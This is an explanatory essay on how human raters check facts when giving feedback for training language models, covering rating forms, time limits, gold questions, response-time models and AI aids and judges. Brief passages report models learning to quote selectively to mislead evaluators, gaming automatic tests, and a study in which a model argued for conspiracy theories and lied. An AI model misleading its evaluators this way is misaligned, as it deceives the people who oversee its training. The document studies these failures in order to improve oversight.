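When a form has only one overall score, a rater can fill it in without thinking about accuracy. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes a more detailed form used for GopherCite, a DeepMind system that answered questions and quoted a web page as evidence. For each of two answers, raters marked whether it was plausible (a reasonable reply to the question) and whether the quotation supported it. Then they chose the better answer.

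The instructions told raters to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false or needed any extra information to be convinced. This rule suits a short time limit because a rater who runs out of time before being convinced has to mark the answer as unsupported, whereas an ordinary form would let them give it a high score.

Extra questions improve training only if the developer uses the replies. Menick and colleagues trained their reward model to predict the two marks as well as the raters' choices. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built a similar system, WebGPT, at OpenAI. They also let raters add other judgments to their comparisons, but trained only on which answer the rater preferred overall. A rater who noticed a false date could therefore affect training only by preferring the other answer.

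Such a form already appears in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The form has a score from 1 to 7 for overall quality, separate labels for particular features, a Skip button and a display of the total time spent.

Asking about accuracy in a separate question doesn't give raters more time to answer it. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, raters were more likely to mark an answer factually wrong if it was irrelevant, even though they were told to judge only the facts. Hurried raters may likewise answer the accuracy question from their general impression of the response.

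### Checking an answer in pieces

Raters can also mark the good and bad parts of an answer. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports that raters took 455 seconds to compare two long answers and mark parts of them, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for a plain comparison. They probably spent most of the time reading the answers, which both tasks required.

A language model then rewrote each disliked part, and each rewrite gave the developer another pair to train on. One annotated comparison produced 10.4 pairs on average, or one for every 44 seconds of the annotator's time. But people can dislike a passage that is true, and a model that rewrites a false date may replace it with another false one. Even the plain comparison took seven minutes, longer than the five-minute limits some raters describe.

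A developer could also divide an answer's claims among several raters. Suppose an answer has 20 checkable claims, one of which is false. Reading the answer takes two minutes, and checking each claim takes one. If four raters have five minutes each, every rater can read the answer and check three claims at random. Together they have a 48% chance of finding the error, because they all spend time reading and sometimes check the same claims. If the developer instead assigns each claim to only one rater, the same 20 minutes of total rater time is enough to check all of them.

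This calculation leaves out the work of splitting the answer into claims and assumes each claim makes sense by itself. A rater can't check "he won it again two years later" without knowing who won what. Raters who check claims separately also can't tell whether the answer misleads by leaving something out, so somebody still has to read the whole answer.

### "Could not verify" and people who know the subject

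Raters who couldn't check an answer have to guess if the form has no option for uncertainty. Suppose 30% of raters check a pair of answers and choose the true one. Of the rest, 70% prefer the false one because it looks better. The true answer then gets 51% of the labels. If half of the raters who didn't check choose "could not verify" instead, and the developer discards those responses, the true answer gets 62% of the remaining labels.

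Letting raters leave a comparison undecided can fail if they do so to get through difficult tasks faster, which earns them more per hour when they are paid a fixed amount per task. If they earn nothing for undecided comparisons, they will probably guess instead. Discarding these comparisons also removes many of the hardest ones from the feedback data. Sending them to another rater keeps them, but helps only if that person has more time or knows more about the subject.

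Companies can send prompts outside a rater's expertise to specialists, who cost more per hour but can cost less per check. A pharmacist paid $50 an hour who can check a dose in one minute costs 83 cents. A rater paid $15 an hour who needs six minutes to find and understand a source costs $1.50. At these rates, the pharmacist is cheaper if the other rater would take more than about three and a third times as long. Google did the opposite in 2024, when it told raters not to skip prompts outside their expertise, Engadget reported.

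Menick and colleagues tested contractors on a set of answers and kept those who agreed with the researchers' own preferences at least 85% of the time. They took all their training data from this group. A test like this can exclude careless raters, but it also favors raters who miss any errors the researchers missed.

### Answers that quote their sources

A chatbot can save raters a search by supplying evidence with its answer. WebGPT searched the web with Bing, collected passages and wrote an answer that cited them. Nakano and colleagues, who built it, wanted raters to judge accuracy without what they called "a difficult and subjective process of independent research". They collected about 21,500 comparisons and told raters that answers should be relevant, coherent and supported by trustworthy sources.

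GopherCite let raters read one quoted passage instead of searching a whole page for the evidence. It used Google Search to find pages, then wrote an answer followed by an exact quotation from one of them. While the model was quoting, the software allowed it to produce only text that appeared on the page, so it couldn't invent the quotation.

Neither team reports how much time the evidence saved raters, but reading speeds suggest it could be a lot. At 240 words a minute, a 50-word quotation takes about 12 seconds to read and a 2,000-word page takes more than eight minutes. A rater with three minutes could read several quotations but less than half of the page.

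Raters judged GopherCite's answers plausible and supported 80% of the time on a set of factual questions, and 67% of the time on questions that asked for an explanation. These figures rose to 90% and 80% when the system declined to answer the questions whose answers its reward model scored lowest, which were less than a third of the total. A developer could use such scores to decide which answers raters should spend more time on, though this would miss errors in answers that the reward model scores highly.

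An exact quotation can still support a false answer. Suppose a chatbot claims that a drug is safe during pregnancy and quotes a web page that says "the trial found no harm to pregnant women". If the next sentence on the page says that only 12 pregnant women took part, the claim is unjustified even though the quotation is genuine. The page could also be wrong or out of date.

Menick and colleagues found that GopherCite could select misleading evidence even from authoritative sources. Their form asked whether the quotation supported the answer, and they did not try to screen out untrustworthy pages. WebGPT had a related weakness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Of its answers, 75% were true, but only 54% were both true and informative.

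Training can make misleading quotations more common if raters reward any answer with a convincing quotation, because the model can then learn to find quotations that persuade. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the trained model quoted selectively from stories that evaluators didn't have time to read. Showing the sentences before and after each quotation would help with some of these cases and add little reading time. Occasionally checking answers against the full source could catch others.

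### Time limits that fit the answer

A developer can also divide the same total time unevenly between tasks. Suppose half of the answers are short, with four checkable claims and half a minute of reading, and the other half are long, with 20 claims and two minutes of reading. Each check takes one minute. If every task has a ten-minute limit, the rater finishes a short answer in four and a half minutes but can check only eight claims in a long one, which gives a 40% chance of catching a single false claim there.

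If the limits are four and a half minutes for short answers and 15 and a half for long ones, the average is still ten minutes. The rater can check 13 claims in each long answer, and the chance of catching the error rises to 65%. This costs nothing extra if the employer already pays for ten minutes per task. If the employer pays only for time used, the average cost at $15 an hour rises from about $1.81 to nearly $2.50.

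Software can count words and estimate the number of claims before a rater sees the task, but the difficulty of checking those claims is harder to predict. A one-line answer about drug interactions may need more research than a page about a famous film. Raters could ask for extra time when a source is hard to find, and the developer could use their requests to identify time limits that are too short. This works only if asking doesn't lower raters' pay or count against them.

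Raters paid by the hour, with no cap on paid time per task, don't lose money by checking facts. But an employer that stops rewarding speed needs another way to tell whether raters are using their time well.

### Gold questions tied to a bonus

Developers can't easily judge a rater by how the finished chatbot performs. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that a chatbot's performance reflects many people's labels, and that the results arrive late and depend on many other factors. It adds that preferences usually have no single correct answer. Facts are often easier to test, because a date can be wrong whatever the rater prefers.

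In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied bonuses that depend on gold questions hidden among ordinary ones. They recommend gold questions that look like the rest of the work and have very certain answers. As candidates, they chose the comparisons on which a reward model was most confident. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time among the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident.

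They then paid 90 people on Prolific to decide which of two answers was safer. Each person judged nine pairs, including two gold questions, and could earn a bonus worth half the base pay by getting both gold questions right. For half of the people, the gold questions looked like the others, while for the rest, the same two questions contained an instruction to select a particular answer.

| Kind of gold question | Accuracy on other questions if both gold answers were right | If at least one was wrong |
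|---|---|---|
| Looked like the other questions | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated accurate annotators from inaccurate ones better, with a gap of 11 percentage points rather than seven. But every annotator could earn a bonus, so the experiment doesn't show that bonuses made anyone more accurate. The difference between the two gaps is also small for a sample of this size.

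Adding more gold questions helps less than ordinary statistics would suggest, because a careful annotator who is almost certain to pass can relax a little and still get the bonus. Liu and colleagues prove that if a company wants to keep annotators at a chosen level of effort, the variance in who passes shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 cuts the variance by about 58%. If effort stayed fixed above the pass mark, the variance would shrink exponentially. Liu and colleagues suggest using between a few tens and a hundred questions.

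Liu and colleagues look for gold questions among comparisons on which a reward model is highly confident, which is a weakness when the aim is factual accuracy. Anybody may be able to judge these comparisons without a search, so a rater who never looks anything up could pass. The official answer could even be wrong if the reward model has learned to favour a confident falsehood. Liu and colleagues suggest that experts review the candidate questions, which would catch some of these mistakes.

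A developer could instead take an answer that experts have checked and change one date or dose, much as Ho and colleagues planted typos in articles. Raters would have to look for the error, and the developer would know where it was. Checking an answer costs about $85 at Niwa and colleagues' price for three annotators, so 100 gold questions would cost $8,500, not counting the work of planting the errors. Over 100,000 ratings, that is 8.5 cents each, or only 20 seconds of a rater's time at $15 an hour. The developer would still have to replace the questions when raters began to recognise them or the facts changed.

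### Using response time as data

A rater who chooses an answer at once may prefer it more strongly than one who hesitates before making the same choice. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, used the drift-diffusion model to combine choices and response times into an estimate of how much better a person thinks one option is than another.

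In their version, the thresholds for the two options are a and −a, and the average rate at which evidence builds up, d, is the difference in value between the options. A choice of the first option counts as 1 and a choice of the second as −1, which gives:

average choice = tanh(ad)

average decision time = (a / d) × tanh(ad)

The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. Dividing the first line by the second cancels it:

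average choice / average decision time = d / a

The table shows why time helps when preferences are strong. It sets a at 1 and uses arbitrary units of time.

| Difference in value (d) | Share choosing the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

A developer would need hundreds of choices to distinguish an option people choose 98% of the time from one they choose 99.8% of the time, but the decision times for the two differ by almost a third. In simulations based on three real datasets, Li, Zhang and colleagues identified the best option more reliably by using both choices and response times than by using choices alone. Response times helped mainly when preferences were strong. The researchers warn that the method needs reliable times, which may be hard to get from crowd workers whose attention varies.

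Later work extends the method to more complex reward models. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, designed a training formula that still works well when its estimate of the average decision time is somewhat wrong. In tests on synthetic data and on preferences between images, it outperformed training on choices alone. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues that labels alone aren't always enough for a reward model to adapt to a new kind of person, and that adding response times solves the problem. Both papers rely on the same account of how people decide.

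Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) found in *ResponseRank* that response time was not a useful signal of preference strength in MultiPref, a dataset of real text comparisons with four annotations each from a pool of 227 crowd workers. They ranked each worker's own times against each other, so that a naturally slow person wouldn't seem to have weak preferences. They suspect that the recorded times also included work on other parts of the form, such as written justifications.

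Agreement among the four workers was more useful. Treating unanimous choices as stronger preferences raised the reward model's score on a separate test, RewardBench 2, by three percentage points. The method also matched the results of ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. But hurried raters can also unanimously choose a confident false answer, which this method would treat as a strong preference.

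Asking workers how strong their preference was helped by only 0.6 points, which could have been chance. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used such ratings more simply, testing models only on comparisons where people had called one answer much better, because those judgments were more consistent. This could discard pairs that matter for factual accuracy, since a rater may call an answer only slightly better when its single advantage is a correct date.

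One way a timer can distort response times is by cutting off every decision at the same moment. Suppose all raters in the table have to answer after 0.25 units of time, choosing whichever option is ahead. Dividing the average choice by the time then gives estimates of 0.8, 2.7 and 3.5 for true differences of 0.5, 2 and 3. The largest difference is six times the smallest but appears only about four times as large. The times contain no information about strength because they are all the same.

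Second, a target time can make raters settle for less evidence, which lowers a. If a and d are both 1, a rater chooses the better answer 88% of the time and takes 0.76 units on average. Halving a to 0.5 cuts the average time to 0.23 and the accuracy to 73%. The estimate d/a doubles from 1 to 2, so the rater appears to have a stronger preference despite being less accurate. This harms the ranking of answers if a rater hurries only on some tasks, for example near the end of a shift, but not if every rating speeds up equally.

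A more basic problem is that fact-checking slows raters down, and the formula treats slow choices as weak preferences. A rater who spends six minutes finding out that a dose is dangerously wrong has an excellent reason to reject the answer, but the formula scores that rejection as a weaker preference than another rater's 20-second choice of the more confident answer. Before response times could help with factual accuracy, a developer would have to separate time spent searching from time spent deciding, perhaps by recording when raters open and close a source.

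### AI help for raters

An AI system can find evidence for a rater, explain it or point out possible errors, but a rater who reads only an explanation may accept the system's mistakes. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people on Prolific to judge 20 difficult claims each, half of them false. Some saw only the claims. Others also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, ChatGPT's explanation based on those paragraphs, or both. A final group saw two explanations, one arguing for the claim and one against it.

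People judged claims correctly 59% of the time without help, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with ChatGPT's explanation. Checking a claim took two and a half minutes with the paragraphs and one minute with the explanation. At the study's minimum pay of $14 an hour, that costs 59 cents and 24 cents per claim, respectively. In five minutes, a rater could check about two claims with the paragraphs or five with the explanation.

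The averages hide what happened when ChatGPT was wrong, which was on 22% of the claims.

| What people saw | Right when ChatGPT was right | Right when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who had no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on correct ones, and many said the explanation looked convincing or they knew nothing about the subject. Showing both sides reduced the harm from wrong explanations but made people less accurate when the ordinary explanation was right. Adding the paragraphs to the explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim and wasn't significantly better than the paragraphs alone.

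The study used a 2023 version of ChatGPT and set no time limit. Its results imply that explanations help more than paragraphs when the system is right about more than roughly 70% of claims. If a newer system were right 95% of the time and people relied on it in the same way, they would judge 84% of claims correctly with its explanations and 78% with the paragraphs.

But the errors that remained would be harder to remove by adding raters. If each rater who sees a wrong explanation has a 35% chance of being right, a majority of 11 independent raters is right only 15% of the time. If they see the paragraphs instead, each has a 54% chance and the majority is right 61% of the time. A developer that cares about systematic error might therefore choose the paragraphs, which are slower to use, even if raters are less accurate with them on average.

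Newer models can still persuade people of falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that was told to argue for or against it and allowed to lie. The model changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions, and people trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy than against it. A later correction reversed the false belief. An ordinary AI rating aid isn't told to deceive raters, so this is closer to a worst case, but it shows that people may not notice when a capable system is misleading them.

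A critic that looks for errors may be safer than a system that gives a verdict, because each criticism points to something the rater can check. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained models at OpenAI to write criticisms of computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' criticisms to human ones 63% of the time. The models also caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code.

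The critic models found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless", mostly in tasks that didn't involve code. The models also reported some bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a rater to mark down correct work. Contractors working with a critic model caught about as many bugs as the model alone but reported fewer false ones.

A critic model could help a rater choose which claims to check in a factual answer. Suppose the critic classifies 90% of true claims and 90% of false claims correctly, and an answer has 20 claims, one of them false. The critic will flag about three claims on average. A rater who spends two minutes reading and one minute on each flag needs about five minutes and has a 90% chance of catching the error, compared with 15% from checking three claims at random. The benefit would be much smaller if the critic made the same factual errors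 as the chatbot, which might happen if both came from the same model.

According to IBTimes Australia, contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers on OpenAI projects may not use AI tools, even the writing aid Grammarly or automatic translation. A ban makes sense if OpenAI wants independent human judgments. If an AI critic were built into the rating form, though, the developer could measure its errors and record when raters followed its advice, which isn't possible when raters consult a chatbot in secret.

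### Replacing the rater

If people mostly follow an AI system's verdict, a developer may ask whether it needs them. In Si and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT alone was right 78% of the time, slightly more often than people who read its explanations. Without the Wikipedia paragraphs, its accuracy fell to 59.5%. With them, it was right 80% of the time when they contained everything needed to settle the claim and 68% when they didn't. An automatic fact-checker therefore needs good search results as much as a hurried rater does.

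Small error rates also add up over a long answer. If a checker wrongly rejects 10% of true claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject at least one claim in 88% of answers that contain 20 true claims. At a 1% error rate, it will do so in 18% of them. Instead of rejecting any answer with a failed claim, a developer can score answers by the share of claims that pass, but then one dangerous error may barely lower the score.

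AI judges can also compare whole answers. In *TaP*, AI judges agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, much more often than people agreed with each other. The AI judges generally agreed with people close to 80% of the time, and one pairing reached 90%. They failed to give a usable verdict on at most seven of 300 samples. This consistency is useful for judging format or tone, but it doesn't show that the judges are right about facts, since models trained on similar text may make the same factual errors.

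Developers already train on many AI judgments. UltraFeedback, a public dataset that Liu and colleagues used, contains GPT-4's ratings of answers to 64,000 prompts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a project that combined human annotators with AI judges, including ordinary chatbots and systems that can take several steps on their own. The team later replaced the weaker chatbots with newer open models. They gave the AI judges the same guidelines as the human annotators, but removed the advice on web search for judges that couldn't browse. A judge without search has to rely on its training, much as a rater without time to look anything up has to rely on memory.

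Automatic tests can replace both human and AI judges for much code and mathematics. They take little effort to repeat, but they reward answers only for the qualities they measure, as Wen and colleagues' experiment with two easy tests showed. No similar test exists to detect when a summary omits an important fact.

People still do a lot of rating, as the size of OpenAI's projects in September 2026 shows. Mercor, which supplies some of the contractors, said it hires people for their "expertise and judgement", according to IBTimes Australia. The number of contractors shows that OpenAI hadn't handed all the work to AI judges, but not what share of training labels comes from people.

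Automatic methods also rely on people to decide what counts as a good answer, write the guidelines and settle cases in which values conflict. *Skywork-Reward-V2* gave each AI judge up to eight labeled comparisons as examples for judging a new one. If a hurried rater had chosen a confident false answer in one of those comparisons, the judge would have had a wrong example to follow. Careful checking is therefore most useful for the examples and test questions that a developer reuses, because many judgments depend on each label.
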